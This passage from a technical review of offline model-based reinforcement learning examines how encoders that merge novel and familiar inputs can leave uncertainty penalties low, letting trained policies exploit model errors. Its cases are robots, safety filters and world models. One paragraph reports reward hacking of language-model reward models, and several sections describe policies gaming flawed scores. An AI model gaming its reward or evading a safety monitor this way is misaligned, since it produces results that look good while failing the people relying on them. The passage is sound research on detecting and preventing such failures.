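expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members from their mean, once any constant offsets between them are gone. With five members, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the error variance is 0.92 and the expected disagreement is 0.08. With uncorrelated errors, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the disagreement rises to 0.8. So the ensemble with the larger error has the lower penalty.

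Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect the shared part of the error from the members' outputs alone. If the true answer at an input increases by some amount h and every member's error there decreases by h, the members' outputs stay the same. The outputs fit both versions of the truth equally well, so telling them apart requires an outside measurement.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found shared errors of this kind in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It tested ensembles whose members were pretrained separately and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind prevented several reward hacks, which are answers that score highly without being better. The paper also notes that methods that account for uncertainty from limited human judgments omit uncertainty in the pretrained features.

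Separate encoders therefore help to the extent that they discard different things.

### Why the guarantee lapses

The guarantee that Yu and colleagues prove needs an admissible penalty, one at least as large as the model's error at every input. The first three premises rule this out. Let x be a recorded input and x′ a novel one with the same features, so that the penalty has the same small value η at both. Write T(x) for the true next-state probabilities, T̂(x) for the predicted ones, and D for the distance between two sets of probabilities. If the dynamics model uses the same features, then T̂(x′) = T̂(x), and the triangle inequality gives

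D(T̂(x′), T(x′)) ≥ D(T(x), T(x′)) − D(T̂(x), T(x)) ≥ D(T(x), T(x′)) − η

The last step assumes that the penalty is large enough at the recorded input x. If the true outcomes at x and x′ differ by more than 2η, the error at x′ exceeds η, so the penalty there is too small. With η = 0.01, any difference above 0.02 is enough. A jammed foot and a free one lead to almost entirely different next states, so the distance between their outcomes is near its maximum.

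This argument doesn't apply if the dynamics model has its own encoder and predicts the outcome at x′ correctly. But the log has no inputs like x′, so it can't be used to confirm the prediction.

A policy can still do well without the guarantee. An error in predicting the next state changes the return only if the predicted state is worth more or less than the real one. The main objection to the third premise is that many of the differences encoders drop are harmless because they don't affect a state's value.

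*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) argues that most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, and that a limited dataset leaves the value of most policies uncertain. An optimizer that selects an overestimated policy will therefore usually have selected a bad one. This seems right for a legged robot, since most unrecorded ways of moving twelve joints end in a fall. The argument is much less plausible for a robot whose encoder has dropped only the color of the floor.

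### Which collapsed inputs can a policy reach?

A policy chooses its own actions, so it can take any collapsed action in a single step if the motors allow it. A collapsed state is harder to reach because something has to bring it about.

During training, the dynamics model determines which states the policy reaches. A model trained on an hour of smooth walking may never predict a jammed foot. If it never does, no jammed foot appears in the imagined rollouts, and training can't reward the policy for causing one.

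The objection is stronger for models that predict the future entirely in feature space. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses such a model, which predicts each feature vector from the previous one and the action. If the encoder has dropped a quantity, the predicted futures don't contain it either, so the policy can't aim for particular values of it. The robot may still reach unusual values in the real world, by accident or as a side effect of an action chosen for other reasons. The penalty gives no warning when this happens, so the policy can fail to avoid danger, but it isn't seeking danger out.

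The fourth premise is therefore most secure for actions, and for states that the model can predict but the penalty's encoder can't tell apart.

### Case A: the reward uses the full input

Whether the predicted score at a collapsed input attracts the policy depends on which parts of the calculation use the encoder's features. For many robots, the reward is a known formula that uses the full state, even though the dynamics model and the penalty use features.

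A small example shows what can happen. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and its true return is

x₁ + x₂ − x₂²

The reward formula gives x₁ + x₂, but the dynamics model has to predict the loss x₂² because it comes from what happens afterwards. In all the recorded data, x₂ is 0 and x₁ is between −1 and 1. For example, x₂ could be a robot's forward lean, which never occurs in the data. A slight lean makes the robot faster, and a large one makes it fall.

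The loss is zero throughout the data, so an encoder that keeps only x₁ fits the data perfectly. The model then predicts no loss at any x₂. If the penalty is the distance from x₁ to its recorded range and λ is above 1, the penalty works as intended for x₁, because moving past 1 lowers the score. But the penalty at (1, t) is 0 for every t, so the score there is 1 + t.

| t | Predicted return | Penalty | True return |
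|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −5 |

If the motors allow values of t up to 3, the policy chooses t = 3. The agent expects 4 but gets −5. Raising λ doesn't change this choice, because the uncertainty penalty it multiplies is zero.

The example also shows that leaving the data can help. The best choice is t = 0.5, and the policy does no worse than the data until t passes 1. With λ = 1, a penalty equal to the true error, t², would have led the policy to the best choice.

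Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound that explains the size of the loss. Let f be the true return, f̂ the score that the agent maximizes, and x* the best input. The regret, which is how far the agent's choice falls short of the best, is at most

min over x of [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max over x of [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first term is small if at least one input's score is close to or above the best true return. The second is the largest overestimate anywhere, however rare. As Buckman and colleagues write, "Even a single large overestimation can lead to significant regret." In the example, with t between 0 and 3, the first term is 1.25 − 4 = −2.75 and the second is 4 − (−5) = 9. Their sum, 6.25, is exactly what the policy loses by choosing −5 over 1.25.

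They also prove that a full-strength penalty removes the term for the largest overestimate if the penalty is an upper bound on the error. At t = 3 the penalty is 0 and the error is 9, so this condition fails and the term remains.

### Case B: one encoder for everything

The reward prediction, the dynamics model and the penalty can all use the same features. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses a world model that is close to this arrangement. It jointly trains an encoder, a dynamics model and a function that estimates the margin to failure around one latent state.

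With a fully shared encoder, a collapsed input gets the same predicted reward, predicted next state and penalty as the recorded input with the same features, so its score is also the same. The policy's behavior then depends on where that recorded input occurred.

If two actions available in the same state have the same features, training gives the policy no reason to prefer either one. For example, every recorded step may have had the same foot angle, and the encoder may ignore the angle. A step with the foot turned sideways then gets the same score as a normal step.

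If the twin occurred only in some other state, the novel action can have a higher predicted return than any familiar action in the current state. Suppose the robot in the log took short steps whenever it carried a heavy load and long steps whenever it didn't. Step length alone then predicts the outcomes in the log, so an encoder can ignore the load without losing accuracy. Short steps had a return of 0.2 and long steps had a return of 0.9. When the robot next carries a load, the predicted return is 0.2 for the familiar short step and 0.9 for the long step, which is novel under load. The penalty is low for both because the log contains plenty of short and long steps. The policy takes the long step, the robot topples, and the true return is −2.

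The incentive to exploit collapsed features is strongest in states where the log contains only cautious or poor actions, because almost any good action from elsewhere in the log scores higher. If the recorded action in a state is already as good as anything in the log, an unrecorded action can't score higher by sharing features with a logged one. This limits the fifth premise, since training doesn't favor a collapsed input whose features match those of a low-scoring one.

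A shared encoder also limits how high the predicted reward of a novel input can be. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) observes that the data leave a learned reward largely unconstrained away from the training distribution, and that reward hacking can occur when a spurious reward there exceeds every reward on the data. With complete collapse, the predicted reward of a novel input can't exceed them all, because it is the same as that of a training input. In the example, no action can have a predicted return above 0.9, but the true return can be arbitrarily bad.

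Giving the dynamics model its own encoder removes the limit on the prediction. If that encoder keeps x₂ in case A, the model might predict the loss correctly, but data at x₂ = 0 contains no information about the effect of changing x₂. The model could equally predict a gain of 2 for each unit of x₂, which would raise the score at (1, t) to 1 + 3t while the penalty stayed at zero. Separate encoders help the penalty only if the penalty's own encoder keeps the features whose effects the dynamics model mispredicts.

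Spurious rewards are easier to remove when they differ from one network to the next. In one small environment, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* combined five reward networks, which lowered the spurious peaks. New agents trained on the combined reward did at least as well as the agents trained alongside it. In the example with the load, an ensemble would not help if every member had learned to ignore the load.

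### Attraction and drift

In case A, each unit of x₂ adds 1 to the score, so every training update pushes the policy further from the data and toward the error. This happens even though nothing in the algorithm represents the error as such.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar search in a simple two-dimensional environment. The policy trained on the true dynamics, so the model had no errors. But each rollout stopped after ten steps, and some states could occur only at the tenth. The algorithm used its value estimates for those states to update the values of earlier states, but never corrected those estimates.

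Performance rose for about 25 epochs. The policy then began to steer toward states with uncorrected estimates, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching them. The final policy headed for an arbitrary one of these states regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues substituted the correct values at these states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy succeeded.

This supports the claim that optimization can find a small set of uncorrected errors, but those errors were in the value estimates and did not involve an encoder. Sims and colleagues also argue that such value errors, rather than errors in the dynamics model, cause most of the problems on the D4RL benchmark. The model would have had to predict rewards of about 10⁸ to explain the exploding value estimates there, but the rewards the agent collected stayed below 10. A policy may therefore fail in offline training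 even when its uncertainty penalty is sound.

A policy can drift in a direction that doesn't raise its score. If the score stays the same along that direction, random variation in training can move the policy, and nothing brings it back. Suppose t is how far the policy has moved, the true return is 1 − t², the predicted return is 1 for every t, and each update moves t up or down by 0.01 at random. The average of t² after n updates is 0.0001n. After 10,000 updates it is 1, so the average true return has fallen from 1 to 0 while the predicted return is still 1.

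Real updates are not independent coin flips, and drift may be slow enough to ignore if the policy starts close to the recorded behavior and trains briefly. Some algorithms make the policy drift faster. Soft actor-critic, which Sims and colleagues describe as the typical choice for training inside a learned model, gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Where the score is flat, this bonus favors spreading actions over the whole available range.

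A penalty based on distance between raw inputs would pull the policy back toward the data. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, prove this for a smoothed version of the distance to the nearest data point. Gradient descent on this distance almost surely ends at a data point if the smoothing gradually shrinks, the start is random and the step size is suitable.

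In case A, half the squared input distance is t²/2, so penalizing it makes the score 1 + t − λt²/2, which peaks at t = 1/λ. With λ = 2, the policy stops at t = 0.5, the true optimum, and any positive λ stops it at some finite t. Distance in the collapsed features is constant along x₂, so penalizing that distance does not stop the policy.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail partially. Suh and colleagues show that it can have local minima away from the data, where a policy following the penalty's gradient may get stuck. When they used an ensemble penalty to plan how to swing up a pole on a cart, random search eventually found better plans than gradient-based search. They suspect the gradient-based search got stuck in local minima, which random sampling can escape.

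### Good detection on average

Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimate on a fixed set of unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring its AUROC. A policy instead selects inputs by their score, which is higher when the uncertainty penalty is low.

The encoder from case A would do well on such a test. If the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over a square, with x₁ and x₂ both between −10 and 10, nine in ten have x₁ outside the recorded range and get a higher penalty than any familiar input. The remaining tenth have a penalty of zero, the same as familiar inputs, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, about as high as the constrained models of van Amersfoort and colleagues scored on images. But the policy can still move any distance along x₂ without raising its penalty.

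A search can also find rare misses by trying many inputs. If a detector gives 1% of novel inputs the same penalties as familiar ones and separates the other 99% perfectly, its AUROC is 0.995. A search that tries 300 random novel inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the misses. LeWM's planner tries 300 action sequences in each round, for up to 30 rounds. A missed input still needs a high predicted return to be selected, and AUROC doesn't measure predicted return.

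*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the same problem affects the accuracy of the predictions. In its example, the true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak of y as a treatment t goes from 0 to just under 1, then falls to zero at t = 1. With the peak at t = 0.99, the best-fitting straight line through the origin has a mean squared error of only 0.0033y², or a typical error of about 6% of y. But its highest prediction is 0.995y at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0.

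A second model trained on fresh data would not reveal the mistake, because the example assumes unlimited data without noise and the new model would be the same line. Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities. They built it so that no assignment could beat a random one, but standard model-based evaluation estimated employment gains of around 60%.

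How much an agent overestimates the result of a search depends on how it searches. Afrin and Shihab show that if an agent picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, and the scoring errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v log K). With v = 1, the bound is 2.1 for ten candidates, 4.3 for 9,000 and 5.3 for a million. The bound grows slowly, so a modest safety margin could cover a lot of random sampling.

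The same bound holds for an adaptive search only if the errors still have mean zero and equally light tails, given everything the search has tried so far. Training a policy can easily break this condition. In case A, every update moves the policy toward larger t, where the score overstates the return by t², so good calibration at the start of training doesn't ensure good calibration later.

### How errors grow over a rollout

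So far each example has involved a single choice. In a rollout, one error affects every later prediction. Fang and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose that the model's one-step error is at most ε at every true state along the way, and that the model multiplies a difference between two states by at most L per step. The error after T steps is then at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

For a 100-step rollout, like ANYmal's, the bound is about 20ε if L = 0.95, 100ε if L = 1, and 2,600ε if L = 1.05. It is only useful if ε is small, but ε must be at least the largest one-step error on the path, so a single collapsed input can make ε large.

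Penalties also accumulate, and they would still discourage the policy if they grew along with the error. Feature collapse prevents this growth. When a novel state has the same features as a familiar one, the model predicts the familiar state's next state and continues from that prediction. Its later inputs therefore look familiar too, and their penalties stay low.

Suppose that ANYmal's foot jams and the robot falls, but the model predicts an ordinary stride. The predicted state has a value of 60 in future reward, while the real state, with the robot on the ground, has a value of 0. With γ = 0.99, this one step overstates the return by 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. An admissible penalty would be at least that large. With λ = 99 and a u of 0.01, which is typical of familiar states, the penalty is about 1. The rest of the imagined rollout is normal walking, so it adds only the normal penalties.

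Shorter rollouts reduce the accumulation of small errors, but they would not help here, because the whole overstatement comes from a single step.

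## What policy-learning experiments show

The small examples above prove that a policy can exploit collapsed features. To show that a trained policy has done so, an experiment would need four measurements, all taken at the same inputs:

1. The encoder gives novel inputs nearly the same features as training inputs.
2. The uncertainty penalty at those inputs is low.
3. The true error at those inputs is high.
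4. Optimization moved the policy toward those inputs.

Each of these is common by itself. Encoders merge many inputs harmlessly, penalties are often low because the model is accurate, and policies sometimes reach strange states by accident. Even all four together would not show that feature collapse was the cause, because the policy might have reached the same states with an encoder that kept the inputs apart. To isolate the effect of feature collapse, an experiment has to change only the encoder.

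### A ball in the wrong part of the maze

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows most directly how a novel state can be encoded as a familiar one. It compares agents that collect their own data with agents that learn from another agent's data, on 31 simulated tasks. All the agents used DreamerV3, a world model that encodes observations into features, predicts how the features change, and trains the policy entirely on the predicted sequences.

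The Active agent acted in the environment and kept training on the results. The Passive agent had the Active agent's whole record from the start but could not add to it. The Tandem agent trained on the same batches as the Active agent in the same order, but started from different random weights.

In one task, a ball had to travel through a maze from the top left to the bottom right. Only the Active agent learned to reach the goal. The median location on its final path occurred 650 times in the data, compared with 54.5 times for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. So the offline policies visited less familiar places, even though they had learned from the same data.

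At one point in a test episode, the Passive agent's ball was in a region novel to the model. When Chen and colleagues decoded the features back into an image, the ball appeared faintly near the goal. The policy receives only the features, so it was choosing actions as if the ball were almost at the goal.

They also trained a separate network to flag unfamiliar features. In the same maze, this network sometimes gave the Tandem agent fairly low novelty scores in novel states where the world model's error was high. They suggest that the encoder had mapped those states to the wrong features. An uncertainty penalty based on this score would also have been low, but the agents' reward included no such penalty for them to exploit. The decoded image and the low scores are single examples, and the study didn't measure how often either occurs across the 31 tasks.

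The Passive agent's ball was already heading the wrong way before it reached the novel region, while the model's error was still low. So feature collapse in the novel region can't explain why the ball went there, though it may help explain why the policy didn't recover.

In another experiment, the Tandem agent used an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. It still performed slightly worse than the Active agent on a hopping task and much worse on a four-legged running task. The two agents had the same encoder, so the encoder alone doesn't determine whether a policy fails. One possible reason for the gap is that the Active agent had corrected the model only where its own policy went.

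Letting the Passive agent collect some data of its own largely solved the problem. Collecting 10% as much data as the original record was often enough to match the Active agent, and a version that collected data only when the model's error rose needed 5.67% on average. This doesn't show whether feature collapse caused the model's errors, since new data would correct them either way.

### A novelty score that sees only predicted features

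*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* comes closest to testing feature collapse. It presents UNISafe, a safety filter that monitors a robot's actions and replaces any it predicts will lead to failure. The filter learns a safety value and a fallback policy inside a world model. It treats a predicted step as a failure if the model predicts a known hazard or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

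One test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The world model learned from images of 1,000 drives that stayed inside a strip. Leaving the strip counted as failure, so the data contained no failures. In a similar example, the model predicted that the car would enter a region missing from its data and then be back in a safe place.

The experiment compared several novelty scores, each with a threshold calibrated on the same held-out drives. Two of the scores used a density model. UNISafe's score was the disagreement among ten networks that predict the next features from the current features and the action.

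| Novelty score | Unsafe states classed as safe | Test drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted features | 44% | 64% |
| Density of the features and the action together | 12% | 77% |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 5% | 97% |

(A passage in the paper's appendix describes the 44% as the opposite mistake, safe states classed as unfamiliar. But loosening the threshold for the ten networks raised their rate from 5% to 56%, which makes sense only if these are unsafe states getting through.)

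The paper's explanation is that the world model tends to predict familiar features even when an action takes the car somewhere new, so an uncertainty score based on those features alone stays low. Including the action in the score helps, presumably because no recorded car steered outward at the edge of the strip.

The fallback policy is trained to maximize the safety value, so it should tend toward states that wrongly look safe. With the weakest score, 36% of drives failed, which fits this account. However, the experiment didn't measure how close the features of individual unsafe states were to those of training states, or whether training made the policy visit such states more often. The paper also notes that density is hard to model in a high-dimensional feature space, which could explain some of the gap between the density scores and the ten networks.

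The experiment changed the score but not the encoder. All ten networks used features from the same encoder and still detected most of the unsafe states, so the features and the action together must have contained enough information to identify those states as unsafe. The collapse occurred in the model's predictions of future features, and a better score could detect unsafe states despite it.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in a different world model, which predicts the features of camera images in two navigation tasks. The paper split the model's predictions at the median error and tested whether a single Gaussian fitted to the features of valid states could separate the worse half from the better half. The AUROC was 0.65 in one task and 0.63 in the other, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A learned score that also used the current state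 reached 0.80 and 0.69.

So a wrong prediction can have features that look ordinary. Any check of this kind would miss some errors, because the predicted state could have followed but didn't. But Alrasheed and colleagues tested predictions on held-out recordings rather than deliberately novel inputs, and no policy or planner used their scores.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, search for the worst outcome that is plausible under a world model, so that a robot can prepare for it. They warn that a learned model may give a high likelihood to physically impossible states, and that the search will then find those states. This would make the robot too cautious. Optimizing a policy for high reward would search for the best outcomes instead, which they did not test.

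### A penalized policy that still failed

The UNISafe paper also trained a policy with an ordinary uncertainty penalty. The penalty was the disagreement of an ensemble, with λ = 0.5. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The policy failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% on a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction.

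Another result from the same experiment suggests that these failures did not come from exploiting a low penalty, although they look as if they did. The researchers trained the UNISafe filter on the same data, with the same measure of disagreement, and let it override the penalized policy. Failures fell to 26% on the normal task and 36% on the harder one. If the disagreement had been close to zero wherever the policy went wrong, the filter would have had much less basis for overriding it.

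The filter also learned from labeled examples of failure, so its benefit can't all be attributed to uncertainty. Tests with another policy, trained online for the same task, help separate the two effects. On the harder version of the task, most of the benefit came from uncertainty. The policy failed in 52% of trials without a filter, 49% with a filter that used only the labeled failures, and 22% with UNISafe.

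The most likely explanation is therefore that the penalty was often present but too weak to outweigh the reward. The paper reports only one value of λ for this policy and doesn't report the penalties along the policy's path, so some failures may still have occurred where the penalty was low. Without the penalty, the policy did worse and learned no meaningful behavior.

But the filter also replaced 60% of the penalized policy's actions on the normal task, and the arm ran out of time in 33% of trials.

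### How closely penalties follow the true error

An older study, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties with true errors at inputs that a policy had learned to reach. It used two simulated robots from the D4RL benchmark, HalfCheetah and Hopper. It trained policies without a penalty inside a learned model and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. It then loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

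For comparison, the study measured errors on recordings of the same robots controlled by other policies. The rank correlation between penalty and error is 1 if the penalty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help rank them.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
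| Largest predicted spread, as in *MOPO* | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

On HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper, the better penalties ranked errors less accurately at the inputs that the exploiting policies reached. So optimization sometimes leads a policy to inputs where the penalty is less informative.

These policies were trained without a penalty, so nothing had pushed them toward inputs where the penalty was low. The correlations could be lower for a policy trained with the penalty, but the study didn't include one.

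The paper found that penalties detect large errors better than they detect distance from the data. With the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the AUROC was 0.90 for identifying the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for identifying the 10% of inputs farthest from the data. The paper connects the weaker result to feature collapse, but it didn't measure any features. A low penalty far from the data is also correct if the model's predictions there are accurate, and the paper suggests that such accurate predictions may be one reason these methods work.

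UNISafe includes tests on a real robot playing Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower. When the researchers changed the color of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the model remained reliable. When they altered the scene much more, the uncertainty rose and the robot stopped.

The 2021 study's tuning results are also relevant to how often policies exploit a near-zero penalty. With the usual settings, which limit the penalty weight and rollout length to at most 5 each, *MOPO* scored 24.9 on one Hopper dataset. With the same kind of penalty, a weight of 39, rollouts of 43 steps and twelve networks instead of seven, it scored 105.8. A larger weight would not have helped if the policy had been exploiting a direction in which the penalty was zero, but the longer rollouts may have accounted for much of the gain.

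### The dispute over random network distillation

A poor final policy isn't enough to tell whether the uncertainty penalty was too low, as a disagreement about random network distillation shows. This method feeds a state and action to a network with fixed random weights, and trains a second network to predict the output on the recorded data. The predictions should be less accurate for unfamiliar inputs, so their error can serve as a penalty.

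Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, found that random network distillation performed poorly on continuous control tasks. The method trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the copy's error as the penalty. Their experiments suggested that this error didn't distinguish recorded actions from others well enough. They noted that the method was designed for images and a small set of discrete actions, and that random networks are known to extract meaningful features from images. Random networks may not extract such features from a robot's joint commands. If the random features hardly respond to the action, the copy will be accurate for almost any action, and the penalty will be too low. They switched to a penalty based on an autoencoder.

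*Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) instead found that the penalty could distinguish the actions, but that the policy couldn't learn to minimize it when the random network combined state and action in a simple way. Changing how the network combined them made the method work.

If the 2021 explanation is right, the penalty was low at the actions the failed policy chose. If the 2023 explanation is right, the penalty there was high, but its gradient didn't lead the policy back to the data. Only the 2021 explanation resembles feature collapse. Both predict a bad policy, so an experiment that reports only the final return can't distinguish them.

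### Information that the sensors did not supply

A world model can also confuse a safe situation with a dangerous one because the two look alike in its observations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) set up two such cases with a real robot arm.

In the first experiment, the robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter trained on color and infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter trained only on color images failed to lift it in 17 of 20.

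In the second, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only color images predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

These failures resemble feature collapse, but in the rice task neither full nor empty bottles were novel, because the training data included both in equal numbers. Given only the camera images, uncertainty about whether a bottle is full is closer to noise than to missing data, so a penalty for epistemic uncertainty isn't designed to catch it.

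Kim and colleagues also estimated how much the observations reveal about safety. On a scale where 1 means that they fully determine whether the wax is overheating, color images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. These estimates are lower bounds because they come from a simple classifier applied to the encoder's features. A low score could mean that the image lacks the information or that the encoder dropped it. One could test this by training a powerful classifier directly on the images. If it succeeded where a classifier on the features failed, that would indicate that the encoder had dropped the information.

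Another result suggests that the sensors weren't the only problem and that the loss also affected how well the robot used the information it had. The researchers trained a model that received color images but had to reconstruct both color and infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although at run time it had the same camera as the filter that had usually failed. It still acted at inconsistent temperatures, so it had learned what to do but not exactly when. Kim and colleagues couldn't determine whether the improvement came from better features or better predictions.

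Extra caution can make up for missing information, but it also blocks more safe actions. After the researchers adjusted both rice filters to allow about the same rate of spills, each filter allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

### Wrong predictions from informative features

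World models can also fail when their features still contain the information they need. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a world model faithful if the features it predicts for the next state match the encoding of the real next state, and if different states always have different features. The second condition rules out complete feature collapse.

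They test the first condition with a measure called latent rollout consistency. The model predicts its features many steps ahead, and the measure compares these predictions with the features the model computes from what actually happened. A perfect model scores 100%. They test the second condition by training a separate network, a decoder, to recover the physical state from the features.

In one experiment, a planner had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. The planner used the exact dynamics, but the researchers added noise to the encoder. As the noise increased, rollout consistency fell sharply, while the decoder remained accurate and the reward could stay high. So neither high reward nor accurate decoding is enough to show that a model predicts well.

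The same mismatch between reward and consistency appeared without added noise. TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from rewards, earned 878 on the cart task when it received the physical state directly, and its consistency after 30 steps was 83.4%. When it received a single image and the true velocities, it still earned 865, but its consistency was only 5.0%. The decoder could recover the velocities from its features almost perfectly. In separate tests with image-trained models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the learned policy and value estimates and planned with the predicted features alone. The reward fell sharply on two of three tasks, which suggests that the policy and value estimates had been compensating for poor predictions.

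The study also distinguishes missing information from information that is present but hard to use. With one image and no velocities, the decoder's velocity error was about 130% of the error from guessing with shuffled answers, since a still image doesn't show motion. Using three images reduced this to about 11%, and supplying the velocities reduced it to about 2%. In another test, the researchers scrambled the physical state with a reversible function, which preserved all the information. LeWM, the planner's model in the *ATLAS* experiments, could still solve the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two or three.

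A wrong prediction is therefore weak evidence of feature collapse. Accurate decoding is also weak evidence against it, at least for penalties based on distance, because a decoder can learn to amplify a tiny difference between two feature vectors while the distance penalty stays tiny. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not measure an uncertainty penalty. They tested rollout consistency on random actions, so the test did not include a policy that had learned to exploit the model's errors.

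### Shared errors and uncorrected values

Two explanations remain that don't require feature collapse. One is that the members of an ensemble make similar errors, so they disagree little even where the errors are large.

If the networks' errors were independent, adding networks should give a steadier estimate of the error. In the 2021 penalty study, however, adding networks improved the match between penalty and error in some settings and worsened it in others. Shared errors could explain the lack of a consistent gain, but the study didn't measure them. The UNISafe car experiment provides some evidence against shared errors, since its ten networks disagreed enough to catch most of the unsafe states.

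The other explanation is the edge-of-reach problem described by Sims and colleagues, in which a policy is trained to maximize value estimates that short imagined rollouts never correct.

This account fits several of the results. The offline agents in the DreamerV3 study greatly overestimated their returns, and one of them did worse than the Active agent even with an identical world model. Longer rollouts, which leave fewer states uncorrected, were also part of the change that raised the Hopper score from 24.9 to 105.8. But errors in the world model could produce the same overestimates, and neither study separated the two causes.

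The edge-of-reach problem explains the other results less well. It doesn't predict that a decoder will show a ball near the goal when the ball is somewhere else. It also doesn't readily explain why changing only the novelty score, not the filter's training method, raised the share of safe drives from 64% to 97%.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies isolates feature collapse as the cause of penalty exploitation. The table lists what each main experiment measured.

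| Experiment | Novel inputs encoded as familiar | Low penalty there | High true error there | Policy moved there by optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline agents in the maze | One decoded image | No penalty, but a novelty score was sometimes low | Yes | Probably, without a penalty |
| UNISafe's simulated car | Inferred from the scores | Inferred from unsafe states classed as safe | Inferred from failed drives | Not measured separately |
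| Penalized block-pulling policy | Not measured | Not measured | Only as an average over each trial | Yes, but not shown to be toward low penalties |
| HalfCheetah and Hopper | Not measured | Penalties compared with errors | Yes | Yes, without a penalty |
| Wax and rice | No, the rice data included both cases | No penalty | Yes | Not measured |
| Pole on a cart | Not measured | No penalty | Yes, but not at inputs chosen for novelty | No, the test actions were random |

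The car experiment is the best evidence that familiar-looking predictions can make an uncertainty estimate fail, and the HalfCheetah result is the best evidence that optimization can reach inputs where penalties are less reliable. Nobody has shown both effects in a single policy trained against the penalty.

Researchers could run a direct test in a simulator with a robot like ANYmal. They would train two encoders for the penalty, one that keeps a knee's torque reading and one that drops it. Both policies would start from the same weights and use the same dynamics model, reward and data. The researchers would set λ so that both penalties were equally strong on ordinary novel inputs. The dynamics model would need the torque as a direct input so that the policy could reach unusual torques in its imagined rollouts.

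During training, the researchers would measure the penalty and the true error at every torque the policies chose. If feature collapse causes the exploitation, the policy with the torque-blind penalty should move toward unrecorded torques where the model overestimates the return, and the other policy should avoid them. Missing sensor information couldn't explain the difference, because the torque is in the input. Repeating the test with correct values at the end of each rollout would rule out the edge-of-reach problem as an explanation.

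## What a bi-Lipschitz constraint guarantees

An encoder can drop a torque reading because nothing in its training requires different inputs to have different features. A bi-Lipschitz constraint adds that requirement. For an encoder f and any two inputs x and x′, it demands

L1 · d(x,x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L2 · d(x,x′)

where L1 is above zero. L1 and L2 are the least and greatest factors by which the encoder may scale a distance.

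The lower bound rules out feature collapse. If an input is at least Δ away from every training input, its features are at least L1Δ away from all the training features. The upper bound prevents small input changes from looking like novelty. If the jitter in ANYmal's joint sensors moves the input by 0.01, the features move by at most 0.01 · L2.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin et al., 2020) gives a reason for tying uncertainty to distance from the training data. It treats classification as a game in which nature may choose the worst possible label for any input outside the training domain. The best strategy is to use the learned probabilities inside the domain and give every class the same probability outside it. A model that follows this strategy has to estimate whether an input belongs to the domain, so it needs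 some measure of that distance.

They conclude that a network needs both a distance-aware estimator, such as a Gaussian process, and an encoder that preserves distances. On the two-moons data, a 12-layer network with a Gaussian process but no constraint on the encoder was confident in regions far from the data, and its uncertainty mostly followed the boundary between the classes. When the encoder was also constrained, the network's uncertainty resembled that of a Gaussian process on the raw inputs.

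### DUQ's penalty on the slope

DUQ, the classifier that measures distances to class centroids, encourages the constraint through its loss. At each training input x, it adds a term of the form

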